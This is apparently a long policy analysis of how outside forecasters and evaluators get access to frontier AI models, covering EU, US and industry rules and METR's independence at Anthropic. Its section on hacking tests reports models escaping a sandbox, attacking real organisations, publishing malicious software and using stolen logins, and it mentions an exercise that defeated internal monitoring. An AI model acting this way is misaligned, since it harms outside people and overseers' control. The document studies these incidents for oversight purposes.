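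Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument is strong for cryptography, because defenders can replace a weak algorithm with one that already exists. The case for slowing down depends on how far behind the adversaries are and how much they rely on the leading companies' work. A pause would give defenders time to switch if adversaries are years behind and learn mainly from published results or stolen models. If adversaries are only months behind and working independently, a pause would deprive defenders of much of their warning.

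The argument applies less well to biology. People can't replace a vulnerable immune system, and a new vaccine takes time to develop and distribute. Discovering a biological danger early may therefore help attackers more than defenders, which is a good reason to limit both the tests and the publication of their results.

### When testing itself does harm

Hacking tests have already harmed people who had no part in them. AISI used to give AI agents open internet access and disable some safety filters, because a real attacker would have similar freedom. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also attacked real targets in AISI's tests.

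Anthropic has reported four other incidents, three in July 2026 and one in September, all in tests that one outside partner had built. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the partner as Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

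The models ran without their usual safeguards, as is standard in tests of a model's full ability. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so removing the filters also removed a layer of protection for people outside the tests.

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. The company evidently considers some transcripts of dangerous behaviour safe enough to share.

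### What changes when tests run in isolation

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's API. Testers must check this isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, state what the model may attack, and monitor its reasoning and actions as it works. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

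Remote evaluators can still work under these rules, but they must first put any software and documents the model may need inside the sandbox. To monitor the model, they also need to see its reasoning, which an ordinary API may not allow. Someone must be available to respond to alarms throughout a run, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A small forecasting group might find it easier to send its tasks to a larger evaluator or run them on the company's premises.

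Moving tests to an isolated environment can also distort a trend. AISI's February estimate was that models' time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months. If losing internet access halved every model's measured time horizon, that growth would appear to stop for 4.7 months. Forecasters can correct for this by retesting some older models in the new environment. They should also count runs stopped by a safety monitor separately from ordinary failures.

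Even a sealed environment can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI's models escaped one by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Pauses in testing after incidents also leave gaps in the data. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume about eight weeks after AISI reported its incident. At the February growth rate, time horizons would have risen by about 30% in that time.

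### Sharing levels and dates without methods

Companies can reserve their riskiest models for people they have vetted. When OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company could remove safeguards for forecasters one subject at a time, since someone studying hacking doesn't need a model that answers dangerous questions about biology.

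Even with vetting, unapproved people can gain access. The Tom's Hardware article *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted hacking model without permission.

Evaluators can also delay publishing their results. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a six-month-old time horizon would be too low by a factor of about 2.4. Forecasters can correct for that if they know when the test took place, so a delayed result with an exact date may be more useful to them than a prompt announcement without one. The cryptography statement omits the discovery dates that forecasters would need to make this correction.

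Averaging results across many tasks can hide which dangerous skill is improving, but it hides this from forecasters too. If one skill rises from 20% to 80% while another stays at 50%, the average rises from 35% to 65%, and readers who see only the average can't tell that just one skill improved. Evaluators could publish averages for broad subjects and give the breakdown to governments and vetted forecasters.

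Public warnings have mostly given dates too vague to check. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a statement in which intelligence agencies also spoke of months rather than years. Neither warning gives a final date or the number of attacks that would prove it right.

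Forecasters could instead make a checkable prediction, such as that by June 2027 some model will pass 60% of a secret set of hacking exercises that AISI keeps and runs under fixed conditions. AISI could publish the pass rate every quarter with the test date and token budget. Forecasters could then extend the trend and score their predictions against the results without seeing the exercises.

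## Who gets access today, and under what rules?

Companies mostly decide for themselves which outsiders to let in and what to show them. The table compares the best-documented cases for each group. A dash means there is no clear public example. Access that one evaluator received may not be available to the others.

| | Academics | Independent evaluators | Commercial assessors | Government bodies |
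|---|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | Small grants | Large grants to METR | – | – |
| Models before release | Rarely | METR, Apollo Research | Irregular | AISI, the US testing centre |
| Full reasoning traces | Open-weight models | METR, from four companies | – | – |
| Token probabilities | Some older closed models, all open-weight ones | Usually the same as academics | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | Public services, open-weight models | Public service (METR, 2024) | – | – |
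| Checkpoints | Open training suites | Apollo Research, in a joint project with OpenAI | – | – |
| Company records | None | METR, mainly at Anthropic | – | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| Time before release | None | Under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Apollo Research) | – | Under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (AISI); up to 30 days under a US order |

METR has had the widest access to records, usually to check a particular safety claim. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For a 2026 review, METR had answers to more than two dozen questions, five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, and a draft of an internal review of that report. A forecaster would have asked other questions, such as how much computing power the next training run would use, and Anthropic would have had no duty to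 answer.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading AI companies' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the companies' expertise. It doesn't mention predicting what later models will do.

### What do the research programmes offer?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have programmes for outside researchers. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, its Researcher Access Program gave up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits for work on AI safety and alignment, so a forecaster would have had to present a project as safety research. Google's Gemini Academic Program gave academics credits and higher rate limits. All three made ordinary API use cheaper, but none routinely included checkpoints, helpful-only models or company records.

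At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 500 million tokens. That covers a test of 10,000 short questions, which would cost $20 at 1,000 tokens each, but not a full time-horizon test, which would cost $5,000 even at the smaller of AISI's two token budgets.

Researchers may also need legal protection. The US government agency NTIA warns in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that companies could take legal action against researchers for breaking their terms of service or infringing copyright. Several people who advised the agency proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect research into AI risks from such claims.

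### Open models as an alternative

Academics who need more than an API can use open-weight models. Anyone who runs one can see its full token probabilities and activations, fine-tune it without asking permission, and keep the same copy for years. The main obstacle is hardware. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte each. The weights alone would fill more than five of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips, and processing text requires additional memory.

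Most open-weight models come without their checkpoints, training data or loss curves, but open training suites include them. The best known suite besides Pythia is OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The institute's researchers also built the model ladder and DataDecide.

The models in these suites are much smaller than frontier models. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took about 400 times as many. An academic can use OLMo to test whether a forecasting method works at all, but applying its curves to a closed frontier model means extrapolating far beyond OLMo's scale, to a model whose developer may use different data and methods.

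### Which rules bind companies?

| Rule | Does it bind companies? | Who gets access or information? | Is forecasting a recognised purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The EU's AI Office | Not directly |
| EU Code of Practice | Only those that sign | The AI Office and outside evaluators | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State government; the public gets summaries | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No, on paper | US government | Unclear |
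| White House accord | No | Auditors the companies hire, and company boards | No |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testers, in some cases | No |
| AEF-1 | Only if a company and an evaluator adopt it | Outside evaluators | No |

The EU rules are the most useful of these to forecasters. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, such as helping people make biological weapons. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, and companies can comply by following a voluntary code or in other ways.

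That code is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). It had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025.

### What does "appropriate" access mean?

The Code tells companies to give evaluators, both internal and external, adequate access to a model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought. It also lists the model version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, past test results and enough computing power to repeat tests. It does not list checkpoints or compute records, which forecasters particularly want.

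"Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what AI companies generally accept as best at the time. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to share activations because no other company does.

The Code's introduction makes that argument harder to defend. It says appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues match the state of the art to their middle access level, AL2, which includes token probabilities. If they are right, evaluators should often get token probabilities. But this is their interpretation, and neither the Code nor the AI Act mentions their access levels.

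The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, could settle some of this with the signatories. They meet in a taskforce, which discussed model safety and systemic risk in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes two cases in which companies can skip outside evaluation. One is when a model is as safe as one that has already passed the process. The other is when the company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator.

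### A week or 20 business days?

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They also found that some evaluators had begun to get more time and to see models' reasoning, but most still had days rather than weeks.

METR's full time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks, so an evaluator with less than a week couldn't finish it. Twenty business days would be enough to run it, fix any problems and repeat part of it.

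Short deadlines affect forecasters less than they affect evaluators who advise on whether to release a model. Forecasters who test a model a month after release lose a month's notice, but they can still add the result to their trend at the right date. Short deadlines matter more to them when the company offers the model's reasoning traces or a helpful-only version before release but not afterward.

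### Free access after release

A less noticed part of the Code may therefore help forecasters more. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

The evaluators also get some of the legal protection that people asked the US government for. Companies promise not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules. Companies also promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

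Forecasters applying for access could also cite the Code's text. The Code provides this access to support monitoring after release, and companies must use their best efforts to include the results in their estimates of when more dangerous models will arrive. Helping with those estimates is therefore one purpose of the access. The company could reply, however, that it only has to admit evaluators of systemic risk.

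Free access still won't give forecasters a complete series of models. It ends when a company withdraws a model from the market, and companies don't have to provide it for models that qualify as similarly safe.

### Companies must make forecasts too

The Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For each risk with such tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

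A company might, for instance, estimate a 20% chance that its models will pass its next hacking tier by June 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of that year. This would be the same kind of capability forecast that independent forecasters make, but made by people who can see the company's training plans. METR (2025) has published sample text for companies to adapt, with a section for these estimates.

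Companies must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, including by using other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ in capability.

The AI Office receives the full documents. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from them. Independent forecasters may therefore never see the companies' estimated dates or be able to compare them with their own. The AI Office could solve much of this problem by publishing old estimates once their dates have passed, so that anyone could score them.

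The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, and Tlaie and Farrell note that the auditors get access to source code and all relevant data. NTIA adds that the act requires platforms to give researchers data in some cases. Forecasters have no comparable right to data from AI companies.

### Compute thresholds

Laws use training compute to decide which companies have extra duties, because a company can estimate it before a model exists.

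| Law | Training operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose, if it can generate text or certain other media |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

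If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would take about 17 months to rise from the higher EU threshold to California's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B passed both EU thresholds but not California's, while Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 passed all three.

A forecaster who learns that a model has crossed a compute threshold knows only the minimum compute used to train it. A model above 10²⁵ operations could have used twice that or 50 times as much. The AI Act also requires companies to record a model's training compute and training time and give them to the AI Office on request, but the office must keep confidential information secret. The office may therefore hold the figures forecasters want, in a standard form, but forecasters can't use them.

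### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These larger developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. A forecaster could learn something about unreleased systems from these summaries, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

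*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and forecasts would be useful evidence. But it doesn't entitle an independent forecaster to test a model or read a company's records.

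New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The Carnegie report argues that California also needs to build up its evaluation system and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California has not yet decided how detailed the companies' published frameworks should be, so it could ask for more of the information forecasters need.

### What the US government gets

A 2023 federal order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If models' time horizons double every 105 days, they grow by about 22% in 30 days, so the government would get a short but useful lead.

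The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes it as a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

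In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't disclose details of the tests, so forecasters can't tell whether the government uses its early access to predict later models. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, now also report informally to a White House office.

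### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent outside auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

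*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to hire its auditor by December 31. Each is also to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. The companies haven't set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the internal controls are meant to monitor what models can do, among other things. Auditors who check them might see capability measurements over time that would be useful to forecasters. But their reports go to the company's board, and the reported commitments don't include publishing them. People also disagree about who should count as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the accord a giant loophole,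 but runs a firm that sells such assessments.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body similar to the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. If the new body ran the same tests on every company's models and published the results, forecasters would get the comparable data series they now have to piece together.

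### The Paris Call and AEF-1

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that they set no deadlines or common risk limits. Forecasters would benefit mainly from faster news of incidents, which sometimes reveal abilities that tests missed.

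AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It doesn't specify what access each method needs, and it binds only companies that agree to it.

That flexibility could help forecasters. A contract based on AEF-1 could define the characteristic under evaluation as how an ability grows across several model generations. Sufficient access would then have to include the older models.

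## Can forecasters with inside access stay independent, and can others check them?

The terms of access also determine what a forecaster can publish. Anyone can refit a trend based on public test scores and point out a step that looks wrong. But when METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it used company records that outsiders can't see, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate is probably better than one it could have made from outside, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

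### What can a company remove?

METR's agreements with companies have varied a lot within a single year.

| METR's work | What a company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Leave without any announcement; redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Which redactions mattered a great deal to the conclusions, in METR's judgement |
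| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Block publication; redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

The October terms were the most restrictive, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, expect different terms in future. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the employee-like access it announced that month, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes.

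A company gives up little control by losing the veto if it can still redact any non-public information, because it could remove all the new evidence and leave only the conclusion. METR's right to tell readers about redactions therefore protects readers more than the lack of a veto does. In November METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It says the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

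Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions may bias what remains. Information that would help a rival is mostly about methods that work, so readers probably see less of the evidence for fast progress than METR did. A cautious reader who relies only on the published evidence could therefore forecast progress that is too slow. The bias may be small, since much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous.

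The forward-looking part of an assessment is also the most heavily redacted. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Forecasters can read METR's conclusion that nothing obvious will stop progress from accelerating, but they can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

An evaluator can check whether redactions mislead. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's draft with and without redactions and commented on the differences. But in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave out private evidence, although Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on that evidence.

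### Silent exits and unflattering claims

In the four-company pilot, a company could leave unannounced at any time before it approved the non-public information METR would publish about it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left. If METR uses the same terms again, the companies with the worst results will have the most reason to leave. Suppose half of the companies that join would get a bad result, and half of those would leave to avoid it. Only a third of the companies in the published report would then have bad results, even if METR described each of them accurately.

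The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR disclosed that it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the exit terms and its everyday decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

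A careful evaluator would leave out a weak, irrelevant claim in any case. The report's fairness depends on whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. If it demanded more evidence for criticism than for praise, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it was true. Readers can't check this without seeing the claims METR dropped.

### Why don't insiders forecast in public?

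METR's confidentiality policy warns staff about public prediction markets and also gives examples of what they can say about AI companies and what they should avoid saying. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks, if public information supports it. METR asks them not to say, except in official communication, that no company has anything close to being able to do a given task.

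A forecaster would most want to hear the second kind of statement. A researcher who has just watched an unreleased model fail a task is well placed to estimate when models will succeed at it, but has to keep quiet. Staying out of a market can also reveal information. If someone forecasts on every AI question except those about one company, other traders can guess that the person has been working there. A general ban on forecasting about AI companies would hide that connection better than a case-by-case ban.

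Because evaluators with inside access keep quiet, nobody can use public forecasting records to work out how much that access improves a forecast.

An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by not showing confidential evidence to some of its forecasters. For example, METR's Ajeya Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, so she could argue in public that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This approach depends on colleagues who have seen the evidence not hinting at what it contains, which readers can't check.

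### The case against relying on METR

SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) questions METR's independence because of its social ties, its staffing and companies' ability to revoke its access. These concerns are serious even if everyone involved is honest. AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and company researchers know one another and may later be colleagues. An evaluator who expects to see the same people at work for years has a reason to give them the benefit of the doubt, and may do so without noticing.

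Revocable access makes this worse because the two sides don't need each other equally. Anthropic can invite another evaluator, while METR can't get Anthropic's records anywhere else. If METR offended one company, others might also hesitate to let it in. A reader commenting on METR's pilot report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The size of a forecasting team also affects its independence. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and they depend on the company's staff to explain what its internal numbers mean. Staff who sincerely believe that AI has made them 12 times as fast may pass on that view along with the data.

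Another critic thinks evaluators have an interest in asking for more access. In a brief on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that real validation requires deep access to companies' internal systems. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* objects that this conclusion creates a standing role for the evaluator who reaches it, and asks evaluators to say beforehand what would change their minds. Evaluators do have this interest, but they may still be right that they need the access. Comparing forecasts made with and without it would test METR's claim.

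Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that evaluators' new access to companies produces useful results. Six people could spend a year inside a company and produce nothing that a reader could use to judge their forecast. For their access to count as evidence, they have to say which records they examined, how they chose them, and what result would have changed their conclusion. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reports. Anyone can rerun a test on a public model, but forecasts from inside a company are harder to check because the internal model may be gone by the time a second team asks to see it.

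These arguments give reasons to expect bias, but none of them shows that METR got a number wrong. The bias could also push a capability forecast either way. A company might prefer a forecast of slow progress when talking to regulators and one of fast progress when talking to investors. Company leaders came closest in Todd's scoring of past forecasts, so a forecaster who adopted their views would have done better than most.

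### METR's and Anthropic's replies

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR doesn't seem to depend on such gifts. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At the illustrative $100,000 for a full time-horizon test with the larger token budget, that would pay for about 710 tests. But METR can't buy Anthropic's compute records or interviews with Anthropic's staff, so it still depends on the company for access.

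Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and with access it grants. Anthropic has also committed to letting METR publish the results of its risk assessments.

METR's best defence of its independence is its record of public criticism. In May METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded. In October, when Anthropic could have vetoed their review, Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic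 did not use its veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

A sceptic can reply that in both cases METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. METR agreed again in November, in its review of the section on automated research, although it thought Anthropic's models might have passed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic may not have minded METR's finding of faster progress either. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors. A harder test of METR's independence would be a case in which it thought Anthropic's risk was unacceptably high, or its progress much slower than the company claimed.

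### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company also needs the company's employees to speak freely. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

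The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

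Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could share something the company had not authorised, and a company could apply a vague rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators, which is the part of the case that matters for forecasting.

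The researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, evaluators who interview staff may not notice. METR, for example, relied partly on staff interviews to learn why progress at Anthropic had sped up. An employee who worries that one badly judged answer could end their career may repeat only what the documents already show, and an evaluator can't easily tell that employee from one who has nothing to add.

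Companies could reduce the fear by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with evaluators. It would be better to let staff discuss everything relevant and have the company redact confidential material from the report before the evaluator publishes it. Employees would then not have to censor themselves in the interview.

OpenAI may have kept working with METR after the dismissals, or at least did not stop it from publishing. On October 22, METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new weaknesses. Some or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals.

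### How much can METR publish?

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Sharing the evidence would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly, because a vague verdict with no evidence behind it would stand out.

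Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as Cotra can. The Anthropic assessment came six weeks after Cotra's essay and fell well short of that standard.

Forecasts may be harder to publish in full than incident reports. An incident report explains something that has already happened, and a company can fix the flaw before publication. A capability forecast depends on training methods and plans that the company is about to use, which rivals would like to know. Many of those methods will be obsolete or widely known after a year, so METR could ask for a clause requiring Anthropic to reconsider each redaction then. Readers could then check old assessments in full and decide how far to trust new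 ones.

### Registering forecasts in advance

Readers can judge a forecaster by results even if they never see the evidence. The forecaster writes down a probability, waits for the outcome and receives a score. A common choice is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

To find out what access adds, the forecaster could record one forecast from public information, then read the company's records and make another. Suppose the first forecast is 40% and the second is 70%, and that 70% is the true chance. Over many such questions, the average Brier score would improve from 0.30 to 0.21, but the second forecast would still score worse on 30% of them. The expected improvement would reach twice its standard error, a usual threshold for ruling out luck, after about 37 independent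 questions.

Inside forecasters would struggle to find enough independent questions. Questions about one company are rarely independent, because a single new training method could decide a dozen of them at once. The forecasters would need to make predictions about several companies over several years, and include short-term questions that resolve within months.

Confidentiality is easier to handle, because a forecaster can publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast file and release the file itself after the event. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. The file should contain some random text, because otherwise an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

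Sealing forecasts still allows two abuses. A forecaster could seal ten forecasts and open only the best, so they have to publish the full list of questions at the start or give it to someone who will check it. The company could also use its redaction rights to keep a bad forecast sealed, so it has to agree to the opening date before anyone makes the forecast.

### Comparing the other remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
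|---|---|---|
| Publishing the access terms | Readers know what the company could remove | The company can still remove it |
| No company veto | Unwelcome conclusions reach the public | Redactions can hide the reasons for them |
| Several evaluators with the same data | One team's judgement matters less | Teams may share the same blind spots |
| Registered, scored forecasts | Readers can judge accuracy without the evidence | Results take years |
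| Public funding | Evaluators don't need the companies' money | They still need the companies' permission |
| A legal right of access | A company can't end access after criticism | It can still cooperate as little as possible |

Publishing the terms costs almost nothing, and METR already does much of it. Using several evaluators costs more and helps only if they make different mistakes. If *n* evaluators each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

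σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Using three evaluators instead of one reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 14% if the correlation is 0.6. Three teams of friends from the same field could easily have errors that correlated, so a company that wants a real check should include some people from outside that field, such as economists or statisticians. Each extra team could also leak secrets, which is a reason for all of them to work on the same files at the company's premises.

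Anthropic has evaluators besides METR and is in early talks with more organisations, including Hugging Face. If each studies a different question, Anthropic will get wider coverage, but nobody else will check METR's estimate.

Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. A review commissioned by the trust would be somewhat more independent of the managers whose work it covers, though the trust is still part of the company's own structure.

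Public funding would do more for small forecasting groups than for METR, which already raises large sums without it. AISI is publicly funded and doesn't need AI companies' money, but it has often withheld the details of its results. A government also has its own reasons to overstate or understate what AI can do.

A legal right of access would do the most to fix the imbalance between METR and the companies, because an evaluator could publish a harsh forecast and still have access the next year. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full November report. But a subpoena would work only once, and forecasters need the same kinds of records every few months. It would also give the evidence to politicians first.

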